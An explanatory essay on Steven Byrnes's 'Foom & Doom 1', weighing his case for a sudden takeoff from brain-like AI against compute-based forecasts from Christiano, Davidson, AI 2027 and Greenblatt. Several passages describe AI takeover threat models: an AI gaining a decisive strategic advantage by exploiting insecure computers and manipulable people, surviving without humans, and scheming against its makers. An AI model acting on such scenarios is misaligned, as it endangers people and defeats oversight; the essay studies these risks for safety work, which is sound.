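# Steven Byrnes's "Foom &amp; Doom 1": the case for a sudden takeoff from brain-like AI

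## The post and the debate it entered

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers post their work. Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from an undiscovered learning algorithm that works on the same principles as the human brain. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such an AI to human level, and that this kind of AI will go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, perhaps in a week. He thinks a small group could do this in a world much like today's. Most people who forecast AI progress expect it to be more gradual, to build on existing chatbots and to depend on enormous data centers.

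Byrnes trained as a physicist. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2012 with research on solar cells and lasers, held a postdoctoral post at Harvard, and then spent six years at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory near Boston, on projects ranging from atomic clocks to brain-computer interfaces. AI safety was a hobby until March 2021, when it became his job, first on grants and now at the research institute Astera. In *My AGI safety research*, his December 2025 review of his year, he dates his main worry to blog posts he wrote in 2019, several years before ChatGPT.

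Byrnes reads neuroscience to work out what algorithms the brain runs. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk magazine about this work, divides the brain into two systems. One starts out more or less blank and learns from experience, as an artificial neural network does. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. Byrnes wants to know how engineers could build the second system safely if somebody works out the first, and he is pessimistic. Shapira's interview with him, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, puts Byrnes's probability of an AI catastrophe at 90%. The second essay of the pair, *Foom & Doom 2*, explains why he thinks that, without a conceptual breakthrough, brain-like AI would scheme against its makers and care nothing for human lives.

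### The terms of the argument

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train first to predict human text and then train further to make it useful. Byrnes uses the term broadly to include models that also handle images, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and "agents", which are models given tools and software to carry out tasks.

Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can figure out how to do whatever humans can do, including long projects, without human help. His test case in *Foom & Doom 1* is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human intervention. The LLMs of mid-2025 could not do that. Byrnes writes that if people were like those models, they could handle narrow pieces of running a company, but some non-human helper would have to keep assigning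 the tasks and coordinating the project. He defines superintelligence (ASI) as AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. Both definitions depend on the ability to learn, so a superintelligence might have no knowledge of cryptocurrency on Monday and surpass every human expert on it by Tuesday.

A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic learning algorithm. LLMs are one, and Byrnes expects AGI to belong to another, which he calls brain-like AGI. He means an AI that invents things and carries projects through using the same algorithmic tricks that let people do so. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he clarifies that he does not mean a simulation of a particular brain or a program that evolves by mutation and selection, and that the AI need not have human drives.

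Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a computer performs while a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training around 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute developers were then using, which would be around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest ability to superintelligence, and "foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff confined to one small group. The mechanism people most often propose for foom is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that improves AI, the improved AI does better research, and so on.

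### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The scenario in Byrnes's title is old, and the best-known person warning of it is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on AI risk. In the typical version, a small team with modest computers builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Nobody outside the team has prepared for it, and the system does not care about people.

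In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson was already arguing against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Hanson's case became somewhat less relevant because he expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano then took up the argument and reworked it.

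In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the technology itself, somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one. The argument depends mostly on the next claim, that an AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would still be extremely valuable and would produce almost as much economic growth and military power. So by the time the strongest AI arrives, weaker AI will already have transformed the economy, and the strongest AI will face many capable competitors. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is about this period, before powerful AGI exists.

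To make the claim testable, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano is therefore predicting several years in which output grows far faster than the world economy has ever grown, followed by even faster growth. He would be wrong if growth jumped straight from 3% to 100%.

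The label "slow" causes confusion here. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used it only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Bostrom called a takeoff of months or years moderate and one of minutes to days fast. Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on that scale. Byrnes's range of zero to two years extends from Bostrom's fast category into the moderate one.

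Yudkowsky did not think the marker fairly represented the disagreement. In a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, he said he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until the AI killed everybody, with no period of explosive growth for economists to measure. The marker can show that a slow takeoff is under way, but if a fast one ends in a seizure of power, the output figures may look ordinary until then.

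One of Yudkowsky's central arguments comes from evolution, and Byrnes would later use a version of it. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes the argument. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, and little evolutionary time separates them, yet only humans build civilizations. This suggests that intelligence has some "secret sauce", and that ability climbs quickly once a system has it. Christiano gives the argument some weight but thinks it leaves out optimization for performance. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so their lack of it is weak evidence of what a nearly human design could do. He argues that AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, so they would notice and sell the intermediate stages.

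Neither man was certain. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Byrnes's answer to Christiano is unusual because he accepts Christiano's premise that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. But he argues that the bad versions won't matter to anybody, because LLMs will already do everything those versions can, and do it better.

### Effort and difficulty

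Bostrom's book also contains a formula that separates the routes to a fast takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the AI, whether people or machines supply it. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. The formula is qualitative because none of its three terms has an agreed unit, but invented numbers can illustrate how it works.

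Suppose that 100 points of intelligence separate the first impressive AI from superintelligence. In one world, each point takes 10,000 person-years of research, and a workforce made up almost entirely of AI does the work of a million people, so progress is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 points a year. In another world, each point takes 0.3 person-years and the workforce is a team of 30, so progress is 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 points a year. Superintelligence arrives in twelve months in both worlds. But outsiders could hardly miss the first world's vast research effort and the computers needed to run it, whereas a team of 30 could work in one office and would be easier to overlook.

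The totals in this example, a million person-years and 30, are close to the figures in the actual dispute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that crossing the gap would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which the world also changes radically within months. By his reading, crossing the same gap in that scenario takes millions of person-years of research.

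Most forecasters of a fast takeoff have the large effort in mind, and for them recursive self-improvement is indispensable. Once AI does the research, optimization power rises with intelligence itself. Write *I* for intelligence, *R* for recalcitrance and *c* for a constant, and the formula becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I* ÷ *R*

If recalcitrance (*R*) stays fixed, intelligence (*I*) grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, they cancel and progress stays steady. Progress accelerates only if *R* grows more slowly than *I*. Forecasters who expect LLMs to take off quickly think that recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, and that the effort of AI researchers will rise even faster.

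Byrnes's argument does not depend on any of this. He thinks recalcitrance will be low all the way from the new paradigm's first impressive result to superintelligence, so an ordinary team working at an ordinary pace would get there quickly. He places the difficulty earlier, in finding the algorithm and getting it to do anything impressive. His version is harder to check in advance because researchers can at least try to measure how much effort it takes to improve LLMs, but they cannot do this for an algorithm that does not exist.

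Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky here, though they agree about the small group, the modest hardware and the unprepared world. Yudkowsky has long stressed that AI could be much better at AI research than human brains, which he considers badly inefficient, and human institutions, which he considers worse. Byrnes expects that to happen too, but late. He thinks an AI that excels at AI research will do so because it is generally competent in every field, and by then the part of the takeoff that people argue about will be over. Self-improvement would shorten the end of an already short takeoff. A rule against letting AI do AI research would therefore stop the process that drives Yudkowsky's scenario but leave most of Byrnes's intact.

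### The intended readers and their response

Byrnes wrote for researchers who think LLMs are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He estimates that these researchers make up more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance, including nearly everybody at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The figure is an impression, based partly on opening the Alignment Forum at random and scrolling through twenty posts before he found one that neither concerned LLMs nor assumed they would scale to superintelligence. He adds that many of these researchers agree, when asked directly, that AI algorithms might change in important ways, but answer every other question as though no such change will happen.

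Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who became the post's most thorough critic, replied that his expectation of a slower takeoff hardly depended on LLMs. He gave about a 65% chance that AGI, if it came before 2035, would come essentially from scaled-up LLMs, and perhaps a 30% chance that superintelligence would. He thought a new paradigm would probably arrive gradually as well. So differing views of LLMs do not fully explain the disagreement about speed, although Byrnes gives them as the short explanation of why he differs from the field.

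LessWrong's moderators added the essay to the site's curated list, and the curator wrote that it had prompted a re-evaluation of part of the strategic landscape. Another reader was alarmed by how plainly correct it seemed, having "just stopped thinking about" other routes to AGI while conversation was focused on LLMs. A third asked what was new, since MIRI had been saying similar things for years.

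A less friendly commenter complained that Byrnes had mixed fairly uncontroversial claims, which he justified, with controversial ones that rested on his intuition. The complaint is partly fair, since Byrnes says he will not argue in the essay for his belief that LLMs cannot reach superintelligence, and he refers readers to earlier work for his estimate of the necessary compute. He says he aims only to show that the story is coherent and deserves some consideration, and he does not expect to convert sceptics.

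Some readers took comfort from Byrnes's premise that LLMs will not lead to AGI. One reasoned that, if so, nothing suggests a better paradigm will appear within five or ten years, given how long neuroscientists have studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Byrnes's own guess, which he holds loosely, is 5 to 25 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that the need for a new paradigm does not by itself put AGI far off, because the timing depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He lists six landmarks in the development of modern LLMs, beginning with the neural networks of the 1950s, and three of them date from 2017 or later. In *My research agenda and work*, also from 2026, an alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience still plans mainly for AGI built on LLMs, but allows that Byrnes's brain in a box could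 overtake it.

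## Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff by a small group

Byrnes does not set out *Foom & Doom 1* as a formal argument, but its main steps come down to four premises.

1. A "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists. The human brain has it, and nobody has yet worked out the algorithm.
2. LLMs lack this core, and no additional data, training or supporting software will take them to superintelligence.
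3. The missing algorithm needs very little computing power. One gaming graphics card (GPU), or something close to it, could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch.
4. Once an AI built on this algorithm does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into a superintelligence.

Four conclusions follow, if the premises hold.

5. Takeoff lasts between zero and two years (from 4, while 3 keeps each training run short).
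6. Hardly anybody uses the new kind of AI before it becomes superintelligent, and the world around it looks much like today's (from 2, 3 and 4).
7. Some AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could overpower all its rivals if it chose to (from 5 and 6).
8. Governments will have little power to delay or steer any of this (from 3 and 5).

In the post, Byrnes argues that the core exists and that little research would remain. He doesn't defend the premises about LLMs and computing power, apart from remarking that different learning algorithms are already known to gain from extra compute at different rates.

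The claim that training is cheap is independent of the claim that research is quick. If the research is quick but training takes a giant data center, takeoff is sudden, but only a few companies can cause it, and governments know where to find them. If training is cheap but the research takes decades, many groups can take part, but the world has time to react.

### The cortex as an existence proof

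Byrnes's evidence for a simple core is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and each layer has its own typical neurons and connections. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers compute. Some come with simulations, but only of toy problems. Byrnes concludes that nobody has the right theory yet, because programmers could turn a correct and complete one into software that sees, talks, reasons and founds companies.

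The idea is much older than Byrnes's post. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong essay, traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. On the rival view, called evolved modularity, the brain is a messy collection of specialized mechanisms, and learning mostly adjusts what evolution has already built. There would then be no core for engineers to find, and they would have to reproduce the mechanisms one by one.

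For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes argues from the brain as a whole. Its design has to fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits a letter. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genes cannot list them and must encode rules for growing and adjusting them. He also gives his version of Yudkowsky's chimpanzee argument, pointing out that people with this one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

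Byrnes thinks that even researchers who expect AGI underestimate what such an algorithm could do. Suppose a company wants AI to take over some industrial design work. Economists expect people to do the research needed to adapt the AI to the job, and researchers who focus on LLMs expect other AIs to do it. Byrnes expects that this research won't be needed. A person using an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first. In the comments, he gave the example of running a restaurant. LLM developers might collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practice in, but no human owner has ever needed either.

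### Objections to a simple core

Christiano and others who expect gradual progress would say that if such a valuable algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where researchers were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

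These cases show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time. But companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI, and nobody was spending that much on better suitcases. Byrnes anticipated this objection and answered with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have settled it, and noted that a proof can be hard to find and still look elegant afterwards.

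Byrnes also considers the objection that LLMs will discover the new paradigm themselves. He expects them to remain research aids, like search engines and code libraries, and says he would hardly care if they did make the discovery, since his subject is what happens afterwards. But a discovery by LLMs would matter to his picture of the takeoff, because the companies with the best LLMs and the most computers would probably make it first, in a world that LLMs had already changed a good deal.

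Byrnes has a better answer to the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm. He points to the cortex, a powerful learning algorithm that people have failed to decipher despite decades of work and billions of dollars. Some readers deny that the cortex is still so poorly understood. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter pointed to newer alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. Several, including Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that all these designs might share a limitation, and that a brain could learn what a transformer learns and more.

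Comparisons with real brains do not settle this. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, a summary of a January 2026 magazine article, reports that neuroscientists have used the resemblance between AI models and parts of the cortex to build much better models of those parts. Badr AlKhamissi, a doctoral student at EPFL in Switzerland who studies the question, thinks the similarity is probably still growing but is not certain. Similar signals suggest that two systems represent the world in similar ways, but Byrnes's claim is about how systems learn, and the two could have learned by very different methods.

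A third group of doubters agrees that LLMs are missing something but looks for it outside the cortex. A commenter who had modeled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the deeper regions. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone*, on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone says that the basal ganglia seem to be heavily involved in making decisions and learning from reward, the thalamus in routing information over long distances, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. So even if the whole cortex learns by one rule, the other regions would still need explaining.

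Byrnes told a different commenter that he thinks the other regions are either irrelevant to LLMs or do things that LLM developers already know about and use, such as learning from reward. If he is wrong, AGI may turn out to be an LLM with extra parts. Developers could add those parts one at a time to products that people already use, and progress would look much more gradual.

### Why so little research would remain

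Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years counts from when the new paradigm becomes clearly relevant to AGI. He considers a paradigm clearly relevant if many people believe it will soon lead to AGI, if people use it widely for intellectual work, or if it produces visibly impressive results. LLMs passed this point long ago. He expects the algorithm that leads to superintelligence to be about as obscure as probabilistic programming until shortly before superintelligence arrives. Probabilistic programming is a branch of AI with some enthusiasts, a few commercial uses and a few good benchmark results, but most people ignore it.

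Byrnes's main reason is that the core is a single simple idea, which leaves little to do once somebody has it. He also argues that LLMs and brains learn differently. LLMs get most of their power from imitation learning, in which a model learns to produce what people produced in the same context. This brings impressive abilities quickly, but he thinks it stops working well at the limit of what people already know. By contrast, a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it whenever the same situation comes up. An AI that learned as people do would have to work up to human understanding without the head start that imitation gives LLMs, and it would look unimpressive beside them for most of that time.

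Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but after that a little more research and more training make it far better than any human. A commenter pointed out a weakness in this comparison. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, and the rules always determined who had won, but an AI learning to do science or run a company has to wait for results from the outside world. Byrnes replied by describing an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once. But only an already extremely capable AI could do that, so his reply does not explain how a weaker one would get through the earlier stages quickly.

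He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created when they had no grammatical language to learn from. He writes that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would never start producing grammar. A commenter objected that in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel had trained a group of AI models from scratch and seen them develop signals with meanings. Byrnes answered that those models were not LLMs and that the experiment involved no imitation. If anything, the result supports his argument, because something like language emerged without examples to copy.

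Another reader doubted that brains do so well without imitation. Children need 5 to 15 years of care and teaching, and this reader knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes changed a sentence in the post to acknowledge that a correct simulation would also need a suitable place to learn, but he thought one would be easy to provide. He guessed that the minimum was a virtual world with blocks to stack, plus free access to the internet and especially YouTube.

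Byrnes then lists ways developers could improve an algorithm once it matches the human brain. They could give it more neurons, run it faster and make it care more about ideas and less about status and gossip. They could also copy it, let the copies learn different things and merge what they learned. Christiano's side would reply that developers can use these advantages earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of an AI that is still below human level. If so, they will have used up much of the room for improvement by the time the AI reaches that level.

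Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff would need an odd bottleneck, one that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of anything that would do this. If researchers get stuck, he expects about 100,000 neuroscience papers to supply the missing details once somebody understands the broad outline. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long series of improvements to LLM algorithms is no guide to brain-like AI, because it comes from LLMs' dependence on data and compute.

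One commenter suggested that there could be a bottleneck if the brain depends on twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. The genome has plenty of room for them, and since evolution proceeds by small steps, each should have been useful by itself. Researchers who found a few of them might get an AGI that was very expensive, or no better than an unskilled worker, and then need a long time to find the rest. The number is plausible, since Marblestone considers 20 or 30 basic processes a possibility, though Marblestone would still call that a small number because neuroscientists could hope to understand them all.

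Byrnes replied that an AI without the essential parts could do nothing that LLMs cannot, so nobody would find it impressive. Another commenter defended him by comparing the problem to building a steam engine. Inventors developed steam engines from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's argument therefore requires both that the essential parts be few and that an incomplete set be nearly useless. What is known about the cortex does not establish the second claim.

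### From the first results to superintelligence

Thirty person-years is two years of work for a team of fifteen, which fits the upper end of Byrnes's range for takeoff. At the lower end, a single training run takes an AI past both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. This requires fast training, and he expects an AI to go from random settings to adult human ability in a couple of weeks. He assumes it learns at least a hundred times faster than a person. But a hundredfold speedup would turn twenty years into about ten weeks, so two weeks would require a speedup of about five hundred. He also allows that training on a single gaming GPU might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data center chips that are far more powerful but still cheap and very hard to track.

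Byrnes doubts that the developers will release the AI before it becomes superintelligent, or even use it much themselves. He expects it to be worse than the LLMs already available for most of its development. Training will cost so little that the developers will not need early revenue to pay for computers. Engineers will do better to work on the next version than to prepare the current one for customers, because there will be many easy improvements to make. Worries about safety, or about the welfare of such a brain-like AI, might delay release further. He allows one exception, an early version that earns money in a niche such as robotics.

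Byrnes uses the idea of "free energy" to argue for a decisive strategic advantage. The term means opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet, such as poorly secured computers, untried ways to make money and people who are easy to manipulate. A superintelligence would see opportunities that people and weaker AIs miss. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AIs will use up the free energy gradually and leave little for a dangerous one. Byrnes thinks that a jump to superintelligence within two years would open up too many opportunities at once. He argues that even five years of widely used, mediocre AGI would not help much, because the superintelligence that came next could still outbid or crush the older systems. One reader was less sure, and thought that a world full of moderately competent AI hackers would be a mess but would also build better defenses.

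Another commenter thought that supply chains would hold a superintelligence back, since chips, robots and electricity all depend on human industry. Byrnes asked readers to imagine that everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels and build more robots, and each new chip would run another copy of the AI. The commenter had expected the power grid to fail within days, but agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry, "painfully and slowly". This suggests that an AI could survive without people, but does not show how fast one could take control while people are still around to resist.

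### When it might arrive

Byrnes's estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050 counting from the post, does not follow from any of the premises. He does not rule out 2030 because LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though they required huge data centers and a large new workforce of experts, which his paradigm would not. Hard problems sometimes stay unsolved for decades, so he also considers 2050 possible. He doubts that anybody will succeed within five years, based on his own impression of where the research stands.

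One commenter gave falling computing prices as a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in mid-2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more groups experiment at that scale. Even so, the commenter gave AGI only about a 20% chance within ten years if progress on LLMs stalled. Byrnes thinks the date makes little difference to what people should do now. People save for retirement and plan for climate change over 25 years or more, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

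### Governance and safety work

If training takes as little compute as Byrnes believes, tens of thousands of actors will be able to build a superintelligence once the method is known. Many proposals for governing AI rely on there being only a few companies that own giant data centers. Byrnes thinks that knowing where those data centers are and what code they run would help only marginally. He believes the dangerous research consists of people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, and that even discussing how to regulate it is a waste of time. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before a court struck the rule down. One commenter says that limits on compute could backfire by forcing the big companies to look for more efficient methods.

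Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he worries that campaigns to slow AI down focus too much on LLMs. Researchers trying to replace LLMs can tell the campaigners that they dislike LLMs too. Almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken.

A long-time volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, replied that the group objects to rising capability under any paradigm. The volunteer wanted the law to forbid any attempt to build more capable and general AI without a robust case that it is safe. This position does not favor LLMs' rivals, though rival researchers could still exploit the public's dislike of LLMs. The volunteer also admitted that restricting most AGI research would be much harder than regulating the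 biggest companies, and would probably have to come later.

A fast takeoff would leave little time for safety work. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could stop to run tests, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. Outside researchers could help only if the secret got out, and then competitors would speed up development. Tests would also be less informative than they are for today's models, because an AI that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later. He also doesn't expect the new AIs to help much in making themselves safe. By the time they could do useful safety research, they would find it far easier to invent superintelligence, which would need only a little more work.

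Researchers therefore have to work out how to control and test brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant. They can start by studying brains, as Byrnes does. One commenter wondered whether this gives safety researchers a reason to build brain-like AI themselves before someone less careful does. Byrnes had already rejected the idea in his conclusion, where he calls inventing the next paradigm part of the problem.

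## The case for a gradual takeoff driven by compute

Computing power hardly matters in Byrnes's scenario, because he expects anyone with a few good chips to have enough of it. Most takeoff forecasters, however, treat it as the main thing to measure. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, first set out this approach in full in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

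### How a compute-based model works

Davidson's model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds an algorithm that needs half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute goes up fourfold. In the model, AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of paid mental work. That work includes designing chips and improving AI algorithms, so as AI does more of it, effective compute grows faster and AI takes over the remaining tasks sooner.

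Takeoff in this model begins when AI can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. Its length depends mainly on the gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much, and his median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years.

The arithmetic is simple if growth is constant. Call the gap in effective compute *G* and the yearly growth factor *g*. Then

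length of takeoff in years = log *G* ÷ log *g*

The AI safety organization Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that the compute behind leading models would grow about 3.5-fold a year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to close. To close it in three, automation would have to speed up this growth. A 100-fold gap would take two years, and a twofold gap less than four months.

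Byrnes's position corresponds to extreme settings of the same model. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need about 10³⁶ FLOP of training with early-2020s algorithms. Byrnes expects about 2 × 10²² FLOP to be enough with the right algorithm. If both are right, discovering that algorithm would make training about 50 trillion times more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, that improvement would take almost 29 years. In the model, efficiency rises steadily with research effort, so the improvement cannot happen in one step.

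Byrnes also expects almost no gap between partial and full automation by the new kind of AI. Davidson's model produces a sudden takeoff if the gap is set close to 1, so it can't test Byrnes's view. Davidson's three-year estimate depends just as heavily on a gap of 10,000, which nobody has measured.

### *AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed

A compute-based takeoff can still be fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median forecasts were later.

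Byrnes reads this scenario as requiring millions of person-years of research, which AI would have to supply. For example, 200,000 copies of an AI working at 20 times human speed would do four million person-years of research in a year. But running so many copies takes enormous data centers, which few companies own, and the AI would already have to be an excellent researcher.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and later raised that figure to 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

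By then their group, the AI Futures Project, had built a new model in which AI automates research in stages. AI first takes over coding, then "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, and then speeds up its own improvement. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

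To predict when this milestone will arrive, the group has to estimate how much effective compute it requires. They first based this estimate on the length of the coding tasks that AI could finish, but nobody knew how long the tasks would have to be to amount to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to start from how much AI speeds up programmers, and extrapolated the part of the speedup above 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that part is 0.5. After three doublings it would be 4, and programmers would work five times as fast.

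The forecast dates moved closer during 2026. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

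In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, putting the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expect that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

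Their methods give somewhat different dates for the research milestone. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Extrapolating the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating workers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. In a newer, simpler model of Davidson's, superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

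These dates rest heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company, and the group could not establish why its model had been wrong. But the model had predicted slower progress than actually occurred, and other forecasters now expect faster progress too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano, long the main defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months. So by late 2026 many of these forecasters expected a takeoff about as short as Byrnes's, but they expected it to start at a few companies whose LLMs already did much of their research, rather than in a small group with an algorithm that almost everybody ignored, as Byrnes did.

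### Greenblatt's reply

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied the compute-based view to Byrnes's own scenario, in which a new paradigm replaces LLMs. Greenblatt expects the first versions of the new paradigm to be weak and inefficient, and whoever has the most computers to get results from them first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much bigger cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

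His example is an early version that needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it already does better at some specific tasks. If a lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, this version needs about 3 × 10²⁶. At the mid-2025 price of roughly $200,000 per lifetime, the training run would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could afford but a small group could not. Greenblatt thinks matching the brain's efficiency would then take a good while. If efficiency tripled every year, closing a thousandfold gap would take more than six years. Developers could use more chips in the meantime, but eventually they would have to wait for factories to make them.

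Greenblatt also denies that a simple core implies quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, but developers needed many years to get from that core to today's models. Even the parts of the brain that learn look much more complicated to him.

Developers could also combine the new paradigm with LLMs, or train it to imitate people on a scale no brain could manage. Greenblatt suggests using 10²⁶ FLOP for imitation training on the best available data. Brains do not learn this way, but he thinks a modified brain-like algorithm would probably benefit, and companies would try it because they would get useful results sooner. The new paradigm would then join the existing trend instead of appearing suddenly.

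Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a takeoff in a basement, but he defined it narrowly. A small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would have to take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group had created powerful AI. The figure also assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of regulation. Byrnes allows up to two years for the takeoff, so one that took six months on ten H100s would support his view but not count toward Greenblatt's 3%.

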